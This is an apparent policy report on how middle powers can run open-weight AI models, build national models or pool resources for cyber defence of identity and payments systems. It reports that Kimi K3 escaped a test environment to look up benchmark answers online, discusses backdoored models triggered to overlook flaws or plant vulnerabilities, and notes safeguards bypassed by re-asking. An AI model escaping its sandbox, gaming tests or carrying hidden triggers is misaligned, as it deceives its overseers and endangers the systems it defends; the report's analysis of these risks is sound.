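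AISLE offers its own record as proof that the system around the model matters most. Fort counts more than 180 published flaws it has found in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE later claimed to have found three flaws in one FreeBSD release cycle, the same number as Anthropic. The company has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record is good evidence for the value of the surrounding system but weaker evidence for open-weight models on their own.

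### What a large open model needs

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, is near the upper end of what a state might want to run. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, so they should take up about 1,400 gigabytes (GB). The download measured in Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) is larger, at 1,561 GB, because each block of weights also needs a scaling number and some parts of the model take more space.

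Most of Kimi K3's layers have 896 "experts" each, and the model uses only 16 of them per layer for any one token. It therefore computes with about 104 billion parameters per token, which makes it fast for its size. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in the memory of the accelerators (the chips that do the model's arithmetic). The following choices are based on memory figures from Hyperstack and another cloud company, Spheron.

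| Hardware | Total memory | Does Kimi K3 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 1,536 GB | No, it is about 25 GB short |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes, with about 740 GB to spare |
| 32 Nvidia H100, in four servers | about 2,720 GB | Yes, with about 1,160 GB to spare |

The model needs 32 of the older H100s, which have 80 GB each. By memory alone, 20 would be enough, but the software splits every layer evenly across the chips, so their number has to divide both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. The next number below 32 that does is 16, which is too few chips to hold the weights.

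Hyperstack rented out 32 H100s for this at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. That was a "spot" price, which lets the cloud company take the machines back when it needs them, so a permanent service would cost more. The set-up was also small for the job. According to its logs, it had room for about 140,000 tokens across all requests at once, so a few agents reading long files would fill it. The model can in principle handle a million tokens in a single request. Runpod, another cloud company, says a single server with eight B300s suits evaluation and light internal use. *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for vLLM, a popular open-source program that runs models, recommends several machines for real traffic.

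Electricity is a minor expense. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 32 of them draw about 22 kilowatts, and the other server hardware and the cooling might double that. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be around $60,000 a year.

Staff will probably cost more than the machines. Ten people at $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year. On chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, a mismatch between two settings can corrupt the model's output without an error message, according to vLLM's instructions, and an operator needs engineers who would notice. It also needs people to maintain the harness and specialists to check what the harness finds. Before connecting agents to real systems, the operator should decide who approves their access and who can stop them, according to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported by TechInformed.

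Many operators can start with a smaller model. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from a Bulgarian computing centre, describes how to run an earlier Kimi model, which has about a trillion parameters, on one eight-chip server. By the same arithmetic as for K3, GPT-OSS-120b needs about 60 GB of memory and fits on one H100.

### What a task costs

AISI compared the cost of running cyber tasks on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and on two older closed models from Anthropic. The first two rows below include only tasks that both models solved on every attempt.

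| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One task, Opus 4.6 against GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One task, Opus 4.5 against DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| One cyber-range run of 100 million tokens | about $85 for either Opus model | $46 for GLM-5.2, $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |

The open models were cheaper, by a factor of 2.5 for GLM-5.2 and about 45 for V4-Pro. But AISI used the prices that developers advertise for their own hosted services. A state that ran the models itself to avoid sending its code to China would have different costs. A year's rent for Hyperstack's 32 chips would buy about 37,000 tasks at Opus 4.6's price, or roughly 100 a day. An operator with less work than that would save money by paying Anthropic, even before counting staff costs. The comparison also leaves out tasks that the cheaper model failed, and V4-Pro got less far in the cyber range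 than either Opus model.

Self-hosting a large model is cheap only if the machines are busy, for example because the operator scans every change to its code or shares the cluster with other agencies. For other operators, privacy and permanent access to the model are better reasons to self-host than price.

### Trusting a Chinese model

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, overtook open-weight rivals including models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). American alternatives include OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, both of which did useful work in AISLE's test.

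The fear that a Chinese model will send data home is the easiest to address. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data anywhere from a machine with no outside connection. But the download may also include ordinary program code, and vLLM's launch commands for Kimi K3 contain a setting that allows the server to run it, so engineers should read that code first. They should also cut the machine off from the internet, because K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

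Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. A developer could train a model to work normally until it sees a trigger, such as the name of a country's payments software, and then to overlook certain flaws or write a patch that opens a new one. No current method can reliably rule this out by examining trillions of parameters. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tests K3 for honesty, misalignment and resistance to misuse, including on the official weights outside Moonshot's control. Audits like this find the problems that testers think to look for, so they would miss a well-chosen trigger.

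The risk of hidden behaviour is a good reason to restrict an open-weight model's role but a weak reason to refuse it altogether, because the danger depends on what the operator lets the model do. If the harness accepts a flaw only after reproducing it, it will reject any the model invents. The model could still leave out a real flaw, but a second model from a different country might find it. Patches are riskier because the operator installs them, so engineers should review them as they would a stranger's code. A closed American model could have hidden behaviour too, and its customers cannot test the weights.

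Using Kimi K3 could also cause diplomatic problems. The Decoder reports that an adviser to the US government has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of using export-controlled Nvidia chips. A state that builds its defences on Kimi may have to explain that choice to Washington while asking for access to Mythos.

### Licences, later releases and chips

Moonshot's licences have become stricter. The Kimi K2 licence, quoted in Willison (2026), only required very large commercial products to display the model's name. The K3 licence also requires companies that sell the model as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year, according to Interconnected, a technology blog. Internal use is free. TechInformed reports that the licence defines internal use as use that does not make the software, its outputs or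 its capabilities available to third parties.

A payments operator that scans its own code clearly meets that definition. A national cyber agency that scans code for banks and sends them the findings may not, since the findings are outputs. It might still owe Moonshot nothing, because it isn't selling a model service, but its lawyers should settle this before it relies on K3. A commercial cloud company that hosts K3 for ministries would probably need the agreement. Interconnected points out that such contracts also give the US government a transaction it could restrict. American courts might treat a download as a transfer of information that the government cannot easily block, but a contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction. A state that rents K3 from an American cloud company could therefore lose access to the model, which it would keep if it had its own copy.

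Future models may come with stricter terms or not be open at all. Moonshot's first model was closed, and the company published later ones because openness brought it attention. Alibaba has explored offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. Developers can also weaken the skills that defenders want. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, and the released version solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. Constantin notes that the older K3 solved only 33.3%, so defenders still gained a great deal, but a developer could remove more next time.

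A state can partly protect itself by archiving every strong open-weight model along with its licence and the software that runs it. But the archived models will protect it less each year as attackers move to better ones.

A middle power also has to import the chips. vLLM's instructions for K3 cover hardware from Nvidia and AMD, which are American, and link to a version for chips from China's Huawei. An export ban would stop the country from expanding or replacing its cluster, but chips already installed would keep working. It would have years to find another supplier, whereas a provider can cut off access to a hosted model in a day.

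### Attackers get the same model

Criminals can download an open-weight model as soon as a national operator can, and its safeguards will not stop them for long. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Mythos 5 in a set of simulated networks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that a successful attack run in those tests cost about $42.

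This is a serious argument against publishing such models, but a middle power does not control that decision. Once the weights are public, attackers have them whether or not the state uses them too. Lambert thinks open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. Earlier in the autumn, he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had changed in the month after its release. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it.

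An operator has more to do than an attacker with the same model. The attacker needs one flaw that works, while the operator has to find the flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed everywhere. The operator's advantages are its private source code and some advance notice of when the weights will be released. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, a gap similar to the eleven days it left with K3. An operator that already has a harness and machines can use those days to scan its open-source components through the hosted service, which reveals little to Moonshot, and can start on its private code when the weights arrive. An operator that waits until then to order its first server will be months behind attackers who rent theirs by the hour.

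## The case for a national model

An operator that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines still has to wait for Moonshot to publish the next version. Supporters of national models want their country to be able to make the next version itself, even if it is weaker.

### Three things called sovereign AI

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for projects that differ greatly in cost and in what they protect against. The most expensive is training a model from scratch. The developer starts with random parameters, adjusts them until the model predicts a huge body of text and code well, then trains it to follow instructions and use tools.

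Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of specialised examples. The South Korean group LG planned to fine-tune EXAONE, its own general model, according to *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장* (최, 2026). A state without a domestic model could do the same with an open-weight model.

The cheapest option is for a country to own only the data, the harness and the computers, and connect them to whichever outside model is best at the time. In ThePrint's *India is mistaking data localisation for digital sovereignty* (2026), Suresh Prabhu, a former Indian minister, and Shobhit Mathur, a university head, warn that keeping data in the country does not by itself give the state control. They argue that control belongs to whoever holds the system's encryption keys or can update it or shut it down.

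| What goes wrong | Model trained from nothing | Open-weight model with further training | Data, harness and computers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign provider cuts off its service | Keeps working | Keeps working | Any rented model stops, and the state has to connect another |
| Foreign developers stop publishing weights | The state can train a successor | The state is left with the last release | The state has to rent a model or use an archived one |
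| A foreign developer has hidden harmful behaviour in its model | Mostly avoids the problem | Further training may not remove it | The state can switch models if it notices |
| A foreign court demands the operator's code | The code stays at home | The code stays at home | The code stays at home only if the model runs there |

All three depend on imported chips. An export ban would hurt a state that trains its own model from scratch the most, because training a large model takes far more chips than running it.

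### What a country gains from its own model

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, made the argument about supply to ministers in July. He compared relying on foreign AI to letting someone else guard your front door, when that guard may throw it open and leave if annoyed. *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"* (서, 2026) reports that Lee wanted the government to prepare as if it will lose access to Mythos.

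A downloaded open-weight model already protects against a sudden loss of that kind. A national model adds protection against a slower loss, in which Chinese developers stop publishing weights and the archived models fall behind. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said that the United States has already moved from open models towards closed ones and that China could follow (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

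A domestic developer's main advantage is that it can collect training data that operators would never give to a foreign company. Executives at Naver Cloud, which leads South Korea's project to build a cyber security model, said they had about 830 terabytes of raw security data, of which about 700 might be good enough to use. *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현* (장, 2026) reports that the data includes records of how malware entered a system and what it did there. Naver also wants the model to learn from the steps experts took to solve a problem, including their failed attempts, which are hard to find on the internet. Secrecy is a weaker reason for a national model. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds growing concern about this among US allies, but any self-hosted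 model keeps an operator's code out of American companies' hands.

That data may be difficult to obtain. In November, 박 (2026) reported concerns in *보안 특화 AI, 사업화 청사진 마련해야* that security firms will not share their core data without a clear business model. A model can also reproduce parts of its training data, so the state would have to guard the weights as carefully as the data.

The need for local language and regulatory knowledge only partly supports building a national model. SK Telecom, which led a losing bid for the same project, said that no dedicated Korean model had yet learned from Korean-language security data or understood the country's regulations (서, 2026, *SKT·업스테이지, '사이버 보안 특화 AI' 개발 맞손*). A model with this knowledge would help with incident reports, fraudulent messages and compliance. It would help much less with finding memory errors, which look the same in any country. An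 operator can also give a foreign model the relevant rules and source code through the harness, without any training.

Training a national model also builds expertise. In ThePrint, Prabhu and Mathur argue that India produces many software engineers but relatively few specialists in operating systems, cryptography and AI infrastructure. A team that has built a model should be better at adapting and testing foreign ones. But the country has to keep that team. Chatham House cites DeepMind, which grew out of British research. Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million, and AI researchers then steadily left for the United States.

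A country with a usable model of its own can refuse bad terms from a foreign supplier, but its bargaining power depends on how good that model is. Anthropic has little reason to improve its terms for a customer whose alternative is far weaker. South Korea also hopes that its own models will help it form partnerships with other middle powers, and Bae pointed to Naver's work with Saudi Arabia on an Arabic model.

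### National programmes in late 2026

South Korea has changed its plans several times in eighteen months. It began in June 2025 with five teams competing to build a model with at least 95% of the performance of leading global models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In August 2026 the science ministry cut the field to teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It eliminated the startup Motif Technologies, whose model had scored 47 on a widely used index of general ability, compared with 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's (Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry defended its weighting of the criteria. A government may have good reasons to value other qualities, but an operator that has to use the winning model for security will care mainly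 about its capabilities.

By July each team had 753 Nvidia B200 chips, and Bae estimated that a model of Mythos's class would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. In October the ministry proposed a separate frontier project on that scale. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) gives the budget as 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), including 3.9 trillion for the chips and 800 billion for training data. The state would receive shares in return for its investment, which companies would have to match. Work would start in March 2027 if parliament approves the budget in December, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划* (2026). The original competition continues, with two finalists due in February, but it will focus more on industrial uses.

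The cyber security model is a third, much smaller effort. In September the ministry chose a consortium of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud, and promised it up to 256 B200 chips for ten months (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). Naver is adding 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won ($150 million). It plans to train a model of about 300 billion parameters from scratch by February, mainly for defence. LG is adapting EXAONE to find flaws and plan attacks. The two companies will then set their models against each other and train each on what it missed.

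LG aims to reach at least 80% of GLM-5.3's performance on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. LG CNS, the group's IT services company, aims higher, to match global models (서 (2026), *LG CNS "보안 특화 AI, 글로벌 모델 100% 성능 목표"*). Anyone can already download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro for free. If LG only just meets the 80% target, South Korea will have a model that is worse at finding flaws than one it could have downloaded.

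India's programme has less to do with security. According to Chatham House, its $1.25 billion strategy supports partnerships between the state and companies to build homegrown models, and aims to widen access outside the big cities. France's Mistral is a private developer with substantial government backing, so it has to please commercial customers as well as the state. It calls itself a frontier company but criticises what it sees as a "religious" obsession with human-level AI.

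### The money, and what it can buy

Stargate, the American data-centre programme built around OpenAI, has a planned budget of $500 billion. The national programmes are tiny beside it.

| Programme | Money | Share of Stargate's $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's "AI Factories" | €20 billion | about 5% |
| South Korea's frontier project (proposed) | $3.5 billion | 0.7% |
| India's AI strategy | $1.25 billion | 0.25% |
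| Naver's own chips for the cyber model | about $150 million | 0.03% |

These sums pay for different things over different periods, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they do imply that no middle power can keep up with American companies in every area. A frontier developer can afford many failed experiments and start on the next model before it has released the last one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that next year's frontier will differ from today's. A state that pays for one large training run may get a good model that is out of date within a year.

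The ratio is much less relevant to a narrow defensive model, because much of Stargate's capacity will serve paying customers and a national cyber agency has far fewer users. Training one frontier model was forecast to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which is within South Korea's proposed budget. Moonshot has also come close to the American frontier in cyber tasks without an American lab's budget, although it is a doubtful example to follow because it has been accused of training K3 on Anthropic's outputs.

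It is harder to say whether a small specialised model can make up for a lack of general ability. Sung Nak-ho, who leads AI at Naver Cloud, told 장 that small models have matched large ones in particular fields, and he accepts losing some ability in science and mathematics. But in 안 and 서 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*, the co-head of LG AI Research says that small models alone are unlikely to close the gap with big foreign companies. The evidence so far fits LG's view better. Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation came with general gains in coding and reasoning. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting flaws, the released K3.1 Pro, which was not trained on material about cyberattacks, scored about 48 points more than K3. Training on that material added only about 10 more points.

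That is one company's test, and coding well is part of finding flaws. Still, it suggests that a state wanting the best cyber model for its money should further train the strongest open-weight model it trusts. Using a domestic model and building a world-class cyber AI are conflicting goals on a limited budget, and Kim Seung-joo, a security professor at Korea University, asked the government to decide which it wants (박 (2026), *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI*).

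### The objection, and the insurance reply

The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, advises Australia not to build frontier AI. It notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all invested billions in domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models. It thinks performance matters most in national security, where a weaker national model would fail at tasks such as finding malware. It wants Australia to press Washington to give allies priority, and to spend its own money on critical minerals, data centres and specialised datasets. The centre accepts that national programmes improve choice, redundancy and skills. But its alternative relies on the US government, which had just blocked foreign access to Mythos, and Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview.

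Chatham House is also sceptical about national models in general. It finds that middle powers lack the computing power, money and skilled people to develop them, and thinks they are unlikely to do so without outside help. It calls full autonomy "unrealistic". But it recommends that states which spread their risks across suppliers build real independence in a few critical areas, including essential infrastructure and sensitive government services, and accept dependence elsewhere. Identity and payments systems belong among those areas, so this advice leaves room for a narrow national model.

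Supporters can reasonably reply that a national model doesn't need to be the best, because it is insurance. But the value of that insurance is easy to overstate unless the model is compared with the next-best fallback. If Washington cut off Mythos, a well-prepared operator would switch to the open-weight model on its own servers, and a weaker national model would add little. A national model would become valuable if open-weight releases stopped for several years, or if the state found something in the foreign weights that it could not accept. In either case, the state would mostly need people who know how to train a successor, along with the data and chips to do it. South Korea already has several model developers and can maintain that ability fairly cheaply. A country starting without any would probably get more protection per dollar from archived weights, a good harness and a small team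 to train the archived models further.

### Work such a model could do

A national model is poor insurance if nobody uses it. Lee Seong-yeob, also of Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose a frontier-level model over the national one as soon as they can get one. Staff would then have little experience with the national model when they suddenly needed it, so it should be in regular use.

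A national model would be well suited to sorting security alerts and reading logs. The volume is high, most individual decisions are simple, and the logs often contain confidential data. SK Telecom's bid proposed a model that would handle incidents from detection to response, reducing the load on monitoring staff. A domestic model could also help during an attack, when a foreign provider's safeguards might block requests containing real attack commands, as they did for Hugging Face.

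Another suitable use is checking every change to private code and settings before it goes live. LG CNS plans a slimmed-down version for public bodies and financial institutions that cannot use outside cloud services. A modest model with good tests could plausibly catch most of the mistakes that the intruders in Taiwan exploited. The national model could also recheck code that a Chinese or American model had marked as safe.

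The strongest model available should still handle deep searches for flaws in operating systems and browsers, and prove when several flaws can be combined into one attack. Secrecy matters little for this work, since most of that code is open-source or widely sold. The national model should also not act alone on live systems. LG CNS sensibly intends to require human approval for every high-risk action, because a model that wrongly disconnected a large bank from the payments switch would cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent.

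## The case for pooling among states

South Korea's proposed frontier project is expensive for one government but tiny compared with Stargate. Several governments could spend far more together. They could build a frontier model jointly, or act as a single customer to buy access to foreign models or the computers that run open-weight ones. They could also share defensive work, with one team scanning the software they all use, confirming the flaws and getting them repaired for everyone. A joint frontier model would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while a scanning team of ten with a rented Kimi K3 cluster would cost about $1.6 million a year in wages and rent.

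### A joint frontier model

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier model. Its figures add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, but Leicht claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
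| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other help for people who lose out | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying up existing developers, such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Paying for American coding agents in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

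The chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts. Most of the roughly 3,000 technical staff would come from American labs, because they would bring the labs' methods with them. Leicht expects a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. If things go well, a frontier model might follow about two years after launch. He told Reed (2026) that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost.

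Leicht thinks a coalition could quickly recruit the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Members would commit most of their money, staff and data centres in advance, and a member that left early would lose its stake.

The plan assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and that the United States cannot be trusted to share them. If the United States does share them, importing is far cheaper, and if the frontier matters less, a free model a few months behind is enough. Leicht therefore rejects cheaper versions of the plan that would only follow the frontier. For the narrower job of defending identity and payments systems, the first assumption looked weaker by November, when the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks.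 Leicht would reply that followers can copy only the models they can see, and that Washington may keep future ones hidden. Still, he doesn't expect the project to happen, and told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website that gives its authors' own views, describes a cheaper route. States would share the cost of training a model and each run its own copy, so no member would depend on another for daily use. Much of the hardware is already in place or on order, including 24,000 chips in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer and over 100,000 in each of five planned European "gigafactories".

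That comes to just over half a million chips, about a sixth of Leicht's figure. The first gigafactories will probably not open until mid-2028. The OECD post's estimate differs from Leicht's mainly in what it counts. It covers the cost of training a model, which the post puts at hundreds of millions of dollars now and several billion within a few years. Leicht also counts the experiments before the final training run and the AI agents that do much of a lab's work. His accounting is closer to how frontier developers operate.

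Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which states would share large training runs, computers and testing but keep control of the applications built on top. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other regulated systems rather than try to match the American frontier, and would use cheap open-weight models wherever they could secure them. This plan is less ambitious than Leicht's but not obviously cheaper, since Brookings still expects it to need several hundred billion dollars. European and national funds can plausibly supply only tens of billions. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes the smaller proposal that Britain and Canada work together on putting AI to use.

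Brookings' best point is its comparison of how Airbus and Gaia-X were organised. Airbus, the aircraft maker, was a company with a balance sheet and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. Companies may manage some of this organisation without governments. Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement in September, though it still needed regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*).

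### Buying access and computers together

A joint buyer can negotiate access to a frontier model once on behalf of many states. ENISA, which serves 27 states, was gaining access to Mythos by joining Project Glasswing, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. But ENISA cannot share the model with Estonia's identity agency or a Portuguese bank unless its contract allows that. Otherwise, members get only findings and advice, and the capacity of ENISA's staff limits how much they receive.

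Sharing computers is easier to arrange. In late October Canada joined EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputer network (TechSpot, *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance*, 2026). Loupia (2026), in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, reports that Canadian researchers and start-ups will be able to use Jupiter, though Europe and Canada together still have far less data-centre capacity than America. The deal is for research and business, and a payments operator would need much stricter arrangements before putting its source code on such a machine.

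A cluster for defence could be far smaller. Ten states splitting the rent on the 32 chips needed to run Kimi K3 would each pay about $56,000 a year. The actual cost would be higher, since they would need spare capacity for days when every member wants to scan at once. They should also agree beforehand whose systems to scan first.

### A worked example of shared defence

Suppose ten states run the same open-source database in their identity systems. One thorough search for vulnerabilities costs $20,000 in model use, about what Anthropic paid for its OpenBSD search. Suppose also that hiring specialists to confirm the findings costs $100,000, writing and testing the repairs costs $80,000, and a small coordinating office costs $100,000. Each state then spends $50,000 on installation. All the figures except the search cost are illustrative.

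| Work | Ten states acting alone | Ten states together |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Confirming flaws | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Writing and testing repairs | $800,000 | $80,000 |
| Coordination | none | $100,000 |
| Installing repairs | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,500,000** | **$800,000** |
| **Cost per state** | **$250,000** | **$80,000** |

Most of the saving comes from having scarce specialists check each flaw once for all the pooling states. Installation costs do not fall, so their share of the total cost rises from a fifth to more than three-fifths.

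The pool could also find more. If ten states search separately and don't share what they find, together they pay for ten searches, but each benefits from only one. A pool could spend some of what it saves on repeating the search with different models, and every member would benefit from all the results.

Pooling would also help software maintainers. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers used to struggle with worthless AI-written reports but now face a flood of genuine ones. A pool could send them one list of flaws with fixes attached, instead of adding to the flood with overlapping lists from ten agencies.

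None of this covers the code and settings that only one country uses. The Taiwan intruders exploited exposed interfaces and guessable passwords, which no scan of shared software would have revealed. States could still share tests that catch such mistakes, for each operator to run on its own systems.

### Free riders, leaks and slow installers

Once the maintainer publishes a repair, anyone can install it. A state that stays out of the pool therefore pays only the $50,000 for installation, $30,000 less than a member. If every state reasons this way, nobody funds the search. A rich state with a lot to lose might still pay for the whole search, but it would choose which software to search.

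One answer is to use public money. In *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026), the Eclipse Foundation argues that Europe should treat open-source security and fast patching as critical infrastructure. Another is to give the pool's members something outsiders don't get, such as early warning and a temporary defence before the fix is public.

Warning members early about a flaw makes it harder to keep secret. If each of ten governments has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw before the repair is ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Members can reduce this risk by giving most agencies only instructions for blocking the attack, and keeping the working exploit with the maintainer and the team that confirmed the flaw. This protection is imperfect because a good engineer can often work out the flaw from those instructions.

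Members will also install repairs at different speeds. If the fastest state needs two days and the slowest thirty, publishing the repair on the second day leaves the slowest exposed for four weeks while attackers study it. If the pool instead waits for the slowest, everyone remains open to a rival who finds the flaw independently. The pool has to set a deadline that some members will miss, and help those members with temporary defences. A state that routinely needs a month will gain little from early discovery.

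Companies have already built pools of this kind. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June, with a shared response team and a single process for disclosing flaws in critical open-source software. Another coalition, Athena, brings together more than two dozen technology and financial firms to repair flaws before disclosure (SecurityWeek, *Tech Coalition ‘Athena’ Targets OSS Vulnerabilities Ahead of Disclosure*). One member, Chainguard, told CX Today that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and delivered more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects (*Athena Coalition Aims to Keep AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Out of Customer-Facing Systems*). Many of the findings may be duplicates or false alarms, so the gap between those totals suggests how much sorting a pool has to do rather than how often it fails.

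The closest government example is Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse that the White House launched in July. Open-source projects and infrastructure operators use it to coordinate their scans, validate findings, remove duplicated effort and decide which patches to distribute first (*Policy Pulse* (2026)). Middle powers could copy the design. They would benefit from many of Gold Eagle's repairs even if they didn't, but the US government would learn of the flaws before they did.

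### Coordination or alignment

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers can align with a superpower or coordinate with each other, and that only coordination "leads to agency". Under alignment, it argues, even a favoured ally has no guarantee of getting the best models in a crisis, and hosting a superpower's data centres does little for cyber defence.

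Chatham House describes coordination as having three parts. States would strengthen the existing network of AI institutes and cyber agencies so that it could share threat information and support cross-border response teams. They would bargain with AI companies as a bloc, relying on the companies' need for customers' trust and stable markets. And countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Britain would host private diplomatic channels for emergencies.

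The next advance on the scale of Mythos will probably come from the United States or China, as Chatham House concedes, and the argument for alignment starts from there. An aligned state commits itself to one superpower in return for access, security and lower costs, and does not have to hold an alliance of middle powers together. Leicht prefers a version of this for now, in which America would build the models and its allies would supply manufacturing, data centres and parts of the chip supply chain. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she writes that tying European industry to American labs would only deepen its dependence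 on them.

Chatham House makes a persuasive case for pooling in a crisis, because ten agencies that already trust each other can warn one another within hours, whoever owns the best model. Its case is weaker on capability, because pooling doesn't give states access to Mythos if none of them has it. During an attack on common software, one warning from a government with a frontier model might be more useful than nine from governments without one. Most states will want relationships both with each other and with a government that has a frontier model, and Britain has openly pursued both.

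### Shared principles and shared capability

In April Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said the country would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this should not be seen as weakening its relationship with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in his first speech to the UN an AI defence partnership with Washington and a push for global AI rules through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. President Trump rejects such rules (Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026)). Krasodomski thinks the plan needs the support of both the United States and China (*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026)).

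Britain's agreements with other middle powers are more modest. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), from October, promises regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, work on common standards, and the use of Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The two countries will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A month later, Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation on computing, military AI and security testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and makes any cooperation subject to available resources.

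Other governments have produced more declarations than tools. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September, Canada's AI minister discussed an international AI safety organisation with G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The same week, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the UN, while the United States opposed regulation (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

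Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call on 9 November, alongside companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results. This should help states that can't test models themselves. But the repository will hold only non-sensitive findings, so an unrepaired flaw in a payments system would not appear there.

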